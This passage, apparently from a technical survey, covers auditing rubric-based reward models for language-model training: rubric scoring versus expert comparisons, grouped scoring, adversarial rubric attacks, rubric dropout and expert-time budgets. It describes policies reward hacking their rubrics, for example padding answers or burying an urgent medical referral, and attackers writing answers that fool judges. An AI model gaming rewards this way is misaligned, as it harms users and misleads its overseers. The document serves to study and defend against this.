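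This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The rubric-free judges also had, in effect, a general rubric. They were instructed to score five qualities, including conciseness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. These instructions penalised exactly the faults the trained model had acquired. Clinicians asked only which answer they would give a patient might object less to the length.

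### Missing criteria or faulty addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but proposes a different cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

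One of their examples closely resembles the fever audit. A user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion is that wordiness in an emergency referral should not distract the user from seeking care. The clinician criticized answer C for the same problem.

The researchers blame the way rubrics usually add up points, which lets an answer make up for missing something essential with several easy points. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

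Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into between two and five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} |w_i|$$

$G_k$ is a group of criteria, $W_k$ is their combined weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only when every $q_i$ in the group is 1.

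Suppose the fever rubric also gave a point each for advice on fluids, clothing and rest. An answer that met the three original criteria but gave no comfort advice would score 3/6. An answer that left out where to seek care but covered fluids and clothing would score 4/6. If the original criteria formed one group and the comfort advice another, with each group scored only when complete, the first answer would still score 3/6 and the second would score 0. But if the second answer also mentioned rest, it would complete the comfort group and tie at 3/6, because the group scores are still added together.

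Grouping also changes what a policy gains by learning one more criterion. With simple addition, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it is worth its share of the weight, here 1/6 or about 0.17, whatever else the answer does. With groups, and assuming the policy meets criteria independently with probabilities $p_j$, the gain for criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in G_k,\ j \ne i} p_j$$

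If the policy already meets each of the other two criteria in the group 90% of the time, the gain is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. If it meets each only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.02, so an easy point is hardly worth pursuing when the policy rarely meets the other criteria in the group.

The researchers trained policies with many versions of the reward. The scores below are averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

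| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
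| Criteria added up, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Since both versions contained the same criteria, this is good evidence that addition is part of the problem. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

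But the table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points without changing how the scores were added. The gain is unsurprising because this criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria check, but filling a coverage gap should work that way. The two remedies together recovered 17.1 points, about the sum of their separate gains. Missing criteria and faulty addition both seem to matter in medicine, though fixing both still left the policy 11 points below the original model. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them helped much less.

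The two explanations call for different work in an audit. If the rubric is missing criteria, the auditor has to ask experts for their reasons and write new items, including some about what an answer should avoid. If the problem is how the marks are added up, the auditor can recalculate the scores from the experts' existing marks, using groups or vetoes, and check whether the new scores better match the experts' choices.

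Individual pairs can help show which problem the rubric has. Neither reweighting nor regrouping the criteria can put A ahead of C, so that conflict points to a missing criterion. An auditor could count the conflicts of this kind, and those that a different way of combining the marks could explain, before deciding whether to rewrite the rubric or just its scoring.

### When rubric-free judges disagree or share a bias

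The case for rubric-free comparison depends on its verdicts being a better guide to quality than rubric scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some reason to doubt this, because two language models that compared the trained and original answers without a rubric did not always agree.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
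| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

These percentages leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In science, that removes almost half of GPT-5.6-luna's verdicts, so it preferred the original in about half of all the pairs, but the disagreement is still very large. The trained model's scientific answers were more complete and more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. An audit that used only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion about whether training had helped, but that conclusion would have depended on the judge. Scientists might disagree in the same way, and their written reasons would then matter more than the percentage.

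The measured loss also depends on the judge. When a model from the same family as the training judge scored the medical answers, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A judge that resembles the reward model is likely to make the same mistakes, so an auditor who uses a language model to save expert time should pick one from another developer. Experts should still check some of its work. On the consensus criteria overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But its worst result against them was on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), which is close to the quality in dispute.

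Policies can also game preferences, for instance by padding their answers if the judges favour longer ones, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics from several automatic methods and measured how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. With one rival method, ChasingTail, the win rate rose from 27.7% to 40.0%. After a statistical adjustment for length, it rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. The gain from *Rubric Armor*'s own method also shrank, from 11.9 percentage points to 4.7.

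Each format can expose some gaming of the other. If experts prefer the new answers but rubric scores haven't improved, the experts may be favouring longer answers, so the auditor should compare answers of equal length before concluding that the rubric has a gap. Gaming that works on both formats will still get through. A long, well-organised answer that covers every criterion but contains one confident falsehood could get full marks and win the comparison, unless the expert knows the claim is false or checks it.

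### Attacking the rubric before training

An auditor doesn't have to wait for a policy to find the weaknesses. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit general-purpose rubrics, the kind that apply to many prompts, on four things:

- structural adequacy, such as whether each criterion measures one observable behaviour
- reliability, meaning whether different judges reach the same scores
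- preference fit, or how well the rubric explains human choices
- adversarial robustness, or how hard it is to earn a high score dishonestly

For the last of these, a language model reads a criterion and writes an answer meant to score highly while violating its purpose. The judge scores the answer, and another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer really is an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that succeed on both counts:

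$$\text{fool rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i \ge 7]\; V_i$$

Scores run from 0 to 10, and $V_i$ is 1 if the second model confirms the exploit. Most of these exploits probably involve fooling the judge or taking advantage of loose wording, because each attack targets one criterion. The attacks would not test a quality that no criterion mentions.

No rubric was best on every measure, and agreement between judges did not predict robustness well. Two of the methods that Roy and colleagues compared produced rubrics with almost the same agreement (0.56 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect), but their fool rates were 52% and 33%.

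The researchers then revised their own rubric with additions such as a cap on the score for answers with a serious fault, or a clause saying what should earn no credit. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519), and neither did the rubric's accuracy in predicting human preferences on ordinary pairs (65.0% to 64.9%). An auditor who tested both versions only on ordinary pairs would have seen almost no difference. Finding this weakness requires answers produced to exploit it, whether by a person or by a training process.

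The fool rate understates how vulnerable a rubric is, because a better attacker would find more exploits. But human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged. Roy and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained on the revised rubric would game it less.

*Rubric Armor* attacks the whole rubric at once, so it can find missing criteria as well. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and another checks that the defect is real. A third model repairs the rubric, and the system keeps the repair only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the wording. For example, if the only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places France in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the location.

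After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, up from 70.1%. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer. The number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics don't explain the improvement. These results are another reason for an expert audit to have clinicians write bad answers that still score 3/3. Other clinicians could then compare each bad answer with an honest one, without the rubric, to confirm that the fault matters.

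### Keeping a format or some criteria out of training

Developers may be tempted to train on both formats if the two together catch more gaming than one. This would probably improve the policy but weaken the audit. Suppose 10% of poor answers get full marks on the checklist and 10% win a rubric-free comparison. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, only 1% of poor answers would pass both tests, and the combination would look very safe on ordinary answers. But a policy rewarded for passing both would learn to write more answers like that 1%. The true share is probably higher even before training, because length and polish can help with both tests.

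The medical results support keeping at least one measure out of training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the kind of score used in training improved, while criteria kept out of training revealed a loss in quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the rubric-free comparison also revealed a loss. Neither study tested whether the separate measure would have stayed as informative if developers had trained on it too, but there is little reason to think it would have.

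In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria from every rubric at each training step, so that no particular criterion was certain to be rewarded. They evaluated the policy with full rubrics from other datasets, using both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

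| Share of criteria removed at each step | Medical score late in training | Science score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what mattered. The stronger judge used a rubric throughout, so the results are mostly about fooling the judge and don't show whether readers would prefer the answers.

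An auditor still needs a held-out test when training uses dropout, because the dropped criteria return at later steps and the policy eventually trains on all of them. The test needs criteria that never enter training and don't closely resemble any that do. *Rubric Dropout* worked better when the researchers removed similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in the reward keeps rewarding the same behaviour. If an auditor holds out "says where to seek care" while the training rubric still contains "recommends a suitable clinic", a good score on the held-out criterion is little evidence of how the policy behaves beyond what it was trained to do.

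When criteria are held out of training, the policy gets no direct encouragement to meet them. Training should penalise a dose that could harm a child, even if the auditor would like to keep that criterion secret. Holding out the experts' rubric-free choices is less of a problem, because developers can still train on the rubric, which an LLM judge can apply to thousands of answers. Auditors can then use the choices to find qualities that the rubric lacks. Once they have found the buried referral through the clinicians' choices, developers can add an item about it to the training rubric. The next audit then needs fresh choices, because the policy may already have learned to satisfy the item's wording without helping the parent.

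## What the combination costs in expert time

Fresh choices take expert time, and a hybrid audit also needs rubrics, checklist marks and people to settle conflicts. The total number of expert hours is

$$H = \underbrace{P\,(t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{review}})}_{\text{each set of prompts}} + \underbrace{S\,t_{\text{score}} + C\,t_{\text{compare}}}_{\text{each set of answers}} + \underbrace{D\,t_{\text{settle}} + K\,t_{\text{revise}}}_{\text{each round}}$$

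Here $P$ is the number of rubrics, $S$ the number of answers experts score, $C$ the number of pairs they compare, $D$ the number of conflicts they adjudicate and $K$ the number of rubric items they revise. Each $t$ is the average time for one of these jobs. If three experts judge every answer and pair, $S$ and $C$ triple.

Auditing a new reward model doesn't require repeating all of this expert work. The auditor can run the model on the old answers and compare its scores with the experts' existing judgements, so experts only need to examine the conflicts. This stops working once developers have trained on those judgements, or once the policy writes answers unlike the old ones. Experts then have to score and compare new answers, though they can usually keep the rubrics.

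### A budget for 100 tasks

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document and 1.92 minutes to compare two. Suppose an audit has 100 tasks with three answers each, giving 300 answers and 300 pairs, and one expert makes each judgement. If the medians are close to the averages, comparing every pair and scoring the answers to a share $f$ of the tasks takes about $9.6 + 23.65f$ hours.

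| Design | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Compare all pairs, score nothing | 9.6 |
| Compare all pairs, score 20% of tasks | 14.3 |
| Compare all pairs, score 40% of tasks | 19.1 |
| Score all answers, compare nothing | 23.7 |
| Compare all pairs, score 60% of tasks | 23.8 |
| Compare all pairs, score all answers | 33.3 |

The hybrid takes less expert time than scoring every task as long as experts score fewer than about 59% of the tasks, but it always takes more than comparison alone. These figures exclude the time spent writing rubrics, adjudicating conflicts and revising items.

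The real hours would probably be higher than these medians suggest. The medians imply about 170 hours for all the judgements in *JudgmentBench*, but the lawyers recorded 242, even after the researchers left out 56 records of more than half an hour. Scaling up by the same ratio raises the estimate of 14.3 hours to about 20 and the estimate of 33.3 to about 47. The comparisons may also have been unusually quick, because each lawyer compared all three pairs from the same three documents and so, from the second comparison on, had already read at least one document in the pair. An audit with a single pair per task may therefore take more than 1.92 minutes per comparison.

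Comparison also loses its speed advantage as the number of answers grows. A task with $m$ answers needs $m$ scores but $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so at these speeds comparing every pair takes longer than scoring every answer when there are six or more.

Other kinds of work can take far longer to score. Graders for *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of students' academic writing, typically needed one to two hours to mark a research proposal against the criteria. At that speed, scoring even a fifth of the tasks would take 60 to 120 hours. Hourly rates also vary widely. *JudgmentBench* values its law-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and its other lawyers' time at $125, so the 33.3-hour audit would cost about $33,000 at the higher rate or $4,200 at the lower one.

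### What the rubrics cost

Many published figures are head counts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the work produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who produced 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. These numbers show the scale of the work, but an auditor can't convert them into hours.

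In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), scientists, financiers and consultants spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria and scoring three answers. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours for 101 research prompts. One person drafted each prompt and rubric, and two others reviewed them. All three were skilled generalists, not specialists in the topic. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, allowed an hour of physicians' time per case, half for creating the case and half for two reviews.

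The rubrics that took the least expert time came from a procedure that resembles a hybrid audit. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked 20 clinicians to compare three to five machine-written notes on the same part of a patient visit. Each clinician picked the best and worst notes, then wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria. The researchers accepted the rubric only if an LLM judge using it scored the best note above the worst in every run. The clinicians spent 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric.

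| Project | What the time covers | Hours each | Hours for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Choosing notes, writing a short rubric and checking it | 0.3 | 30 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Creating and reviewing a case (planned time) | 1 | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompt, rubric and scores for three answers | 10–20 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Building the benchmark, with three people per prompt | 28 | 2,800 |

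Adding even the lowest figure would nearly double the 33.3-hour budget, and adding the highest would make judging answers a very small part of the total. The projects covered different work, so the range doesn't show that one method is a hundred times as efficient as another. But an auditor who needs new rubrics should budget for those first.

The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study created 5,797 rubrics, and nearly half failed the acceptance test. These failures are wasted effort for a benchmark but worth reading in an audit, because a rubric that can't reproduce its own author's choice may have a coverage gap. A rubric can also pass fairly easily without covering everything, since it only has to separate the best note from the worst.

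Reusing rubrics over several rounds can make up for the time experts spend writing them. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that makes the note-writing system, used the rubrics on seven versions of it, so the clinicians' time averaged about 131 hours per version. But the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the later scores were perfect, which left less for the rubrics to distinguish. Two clinicians' rubrics also ranked the same notes less consistently, with a typical correlation of about 0.4 for the last three versions, compared with about 0.5 for the first four. Clinicians therefore eventually need to spend time writing new rubrics, even if the prompts stay the same.

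A language model wrote rubrics for the same cases at about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician paid $100 an hour. On the first four versions, agreement between the model's rubrics and the clinicians' was lower than agreement among the clinicians' own rubrics. On the last three, it was about as high or higher. Shah and colleagues caution that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different things. Both rubrics could also leave out the same things, so their agreement is weak support for using cheap rubrics to look for coverage gaps.

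### Paying experts to review drafts

Having a model draft the criteria may save experts time, depending on how much correction the drafts need. Six experts still spent about 150 hours on the rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit slides, although two language models had written the first drafts.

In *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three medical experts independently vote to keep or delete each drafted criterion and can suggest changes. A criterion is kept if at least two of them vote for it, and the researchers then merge duplicates and revise the wording. If each expert took ten seconds per criterion, voting alone on 60,000 criteria, roughly the size of the finished benchmark, would take a combined 500 hours.

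*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to direct experts' attention to criteria that look compound, ambiguous or otherwise faulty. An expert decides whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion, and another reviewer then repeats the check. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds.

Both procedures are good at improving existing criteria, but neither gives the expert an option to add one. A reviewer could suggest a new criterion in a comment, but a clinician voting on three sensible fever criteria has little reason to consider whether a parent can find the referral. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch because they worried that drafts would anchor reviewers. *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of workplace tasks, comes closer to what an audit needs because its reviewers were told to check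 for completeness as well as correctness. Its 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, so the drafts still needed a lot of work.

Expert-written criteria need review too. In Wang and colleagues' project, reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage during development. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the finished criteria in Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, but only after a second expert had edited the rubrics. Spot checks can reduce the time this review takes once the early problems are fixed. For *Xpertbench* (2026), at least one other expert reviewed each rubric, but senior experts checked only about 30% of the tasks.

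Letting a model polish the experts' wording may not be worth the time it saves. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria, LLM judges' agreement with human marks fell by about 20 points out of 100. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points.

### Scoring only some of the tasks

In the budget above, comparing every pair but scoring only a fifth of the tasks saves 19 hours of judging. It may also save more than 2,200 hours on rubrics, because the auditor needs 20 instead of 100 and each takes 28 hours. The rubric saving disappears if experts compare answers with the rubric in view, or if an LLM judge scores the remaining tasks, because every task then needs a rubric.

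The same expert should use both formats on the overlapping tasks, and the auditor should pick those tasks at random. A small overlap can still miss a rare problem. If a coverage gap affects five of the 100 tasks, a random 20 will include none of the five 32% of the time. The overlap also yields only 60 pairs with both a choice and a set of marks, which is enough to expose a common conflict but not to support a detailed account of what experts value. For a criterion that 85% of answers meet, the margin of error on its fitted weight would be about ±1.1, nearly as large as the experts' weight of 1.2 on where to seek care.

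Adjudication would take less time with a smaller overlap. Suppose a fifth of the pairs show a conflict and two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every conflict. With full overlap, 60 conflicts take 20 hours, twice as long as making all the comparisons. If only a fifth of the tasks overlap, 12 conflicts take four hours. A repair like those in *RubricCraft* is made once for each rubric, but experts then have to mark every scored answer on the new item. At a minute per answer, one new item takes five hours for 300 answers and one hour for 60.

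### Choosing pairs as the results come in

An auditor can also skip comparisons with predictable results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the difference between two answers' scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched answers and 0.09 when one is a 90% favourite, so the close pair gives almost three times as much information. Adaptive methods re-estimate the scores after each batch and send experts the closest pairs next.

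Inferring preferences saves little expert time when each task has only three answers. If a clinician prefers A to C and C to B, the auditor can infer that A beats B and skip the third comparison, but on average this removes only one comparison in nine. The savings grow with the number of answers. Ranking ten answers takes at most 25 comparisons if experts never contradict themselves, compared with 45 to judge every pair. Experts do contradict themselves, so repeat comparisons use up some of the saving. The painting experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* judged only half the possible pairs, without adaptive selection.

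The danger depends on whose scores determine which pairs experts compare. If the auditor uses the reward model's scores to find close pairs, experts will rarely see the pairs the model gets confidently wrong. For example, if the model scores a dangerous answer three points above a safe one, an adaptive method would skip that pair. Scores fitted to the experts' own choices are safer, but inferring the results of skipped comparisons still hides cases where experts would have chosen A over C, C over B and B over A, perhaps because a different quality decided each choice.

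### Sending experts only the conflicts

Escalation saves the most expert time. An LLM judge applies the rubric to every answer, the auditor compares the results with the reward model's scores, and experts see only the pairs on which the two disagree or either result is uncertain. Shaik and colleagues do something similar with people in one part of their benchmark. Two annotators check each question, and a third looks at it only if they disagree.

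If the judge and the reward model favour the same answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, experts need 6.4 hours to compare the other 200, whereas comparing all 1,000 would take 32 hours. But the pair of A and C would be among the 800, because the rubric and the reward model both favour C, so no clinician would see the buried referral. Escalating low-confidence pairs wouldn't help, because neither the judge nor the reward model would have low confidence on this one.

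The auditor therefore has to send experts a random sample of the agreements too. The experts should compare these pairs without the rubric, since it may be the source of the shared mistake. The auditor should mix the pairs with the conflicts so that the experts can't tell which is which. A sample of 100 adds 3.2 hours. If experts reject the agreed winner in eight of the 100, the best estimate is 64 shared errors among the 800 agreements, with a plausible range of about 35 to 120.

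Finding no errors is reassuring only up to a point. If the true error rate is $q$, a sample of $n$ pairs contains no errors with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A sample of 100 pairs with no errors is still compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, or 24 of the 800 pairs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs and 9.6 hours. Even 1% may be too high for a fault that could kill a child, and deliberately writing bad answers is a better way to look for such a fault.

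The auditor also has to weight the results. Imagine that experts side with the reward model in 90 of the 200 conflicts and in 92 of the 100 sampled agreements. Pooling the 300 pairs gives an agreement rate of 61%, which is far too low because conflicts are overrepresented. The right estimate is

$$0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.826$$

or about 83%.

How well escalation works depends on the judge. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels correlated with the lawyers' ranking at only 0.20 on average when both used rubrics, and at 0.38 when both compared documents. Rankings of three levels are a crude measure, but a judge that differs from experts this much would escalate many pairs that didn't need their attention and miss many that did.

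### Correcting an LLM judge with a sample of expert marks

An LLM judge can also take over most of the scoring. Wang and colleagues put the cost of judging their benchmark at about $12 with one model, so money is hardly a constraint. The auditor has experts mark a random sample as well, and uses it to correct the judge's average:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (E_i - J_i)$$

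$J_i$ is 1 if the judge passes answer $i$ on the criterion, and $E_i$ is the expert's mark on the same answer. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 1,000 answers on the dose criterion. On a sample of 100, it passes 86 and the experts pass 80, a difference of 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85% − 6% = 79%.

A judge saves less expert time than its price suggests. If the judge and the experts disagree on ten of those 100 answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the experts' marks alone. Reaching 3.1 without the judge would take about 166 expert marks, so the judge saves 66. For a criterion that only 5% of answers fail, a judge with the same error rate would make the estimate less precise than using the experts' marks alone. Serious failures are often this rare, so an auditor can't assume that a judge will help where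 accuracy matters most.

Whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on how much experts agree. Akyürek and colleagues found that, on 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (0.61 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect). Experts agreed much more closely on Wang and colleagues' criteria (0.91), so a judge would need to agree with them more closely to do as well as another expert. In Gong and colleagues' test on 300 cases, the majority verdicts of a three-judge panel scored 75 to 79 out of 100 for matching experts' verdicts.

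The sample has to come from the current policy's answers, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training, as the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. An old calibration sample wouldn't show this. The correction applies only to averages, so it doesn't identify which answers the judge marked wrongly. It also can't reveal qualities missing from the rubric.

### Equal budgets

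None of the studies in this section compared what a full hybrid audit finds with what either format alone finds in the same number of expert hours. Shah and colleagues come closest to measuring a hybrid's cost, but they had no group of clinicians who spent 919 hours only comparing pairs of notes or only writing rubrics. *JudgmentBench* compared the two formats but did not combine them.

Based on these timings, experts could use 33.3 hours to make about 1,040 comparisons, score about 420 answers, or make 300 comparisons and score 300 answers. If the reward model agrees with experts on three quarters of pairs, 1,040 comparisons measure that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, and 300 measure it to within about 4.9. The hybrid audit's loss of precision is justified only if it explains errors that comparisons alone would only count.

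A fair trial would give three groups of clinicians the same number of hours, including the time to write any rubrics, to audit a reward model with known faults. One group would only compare answers, one would only score them, and one would do both. The researchers would count the faults each group found and described well enough for a developer to fix.
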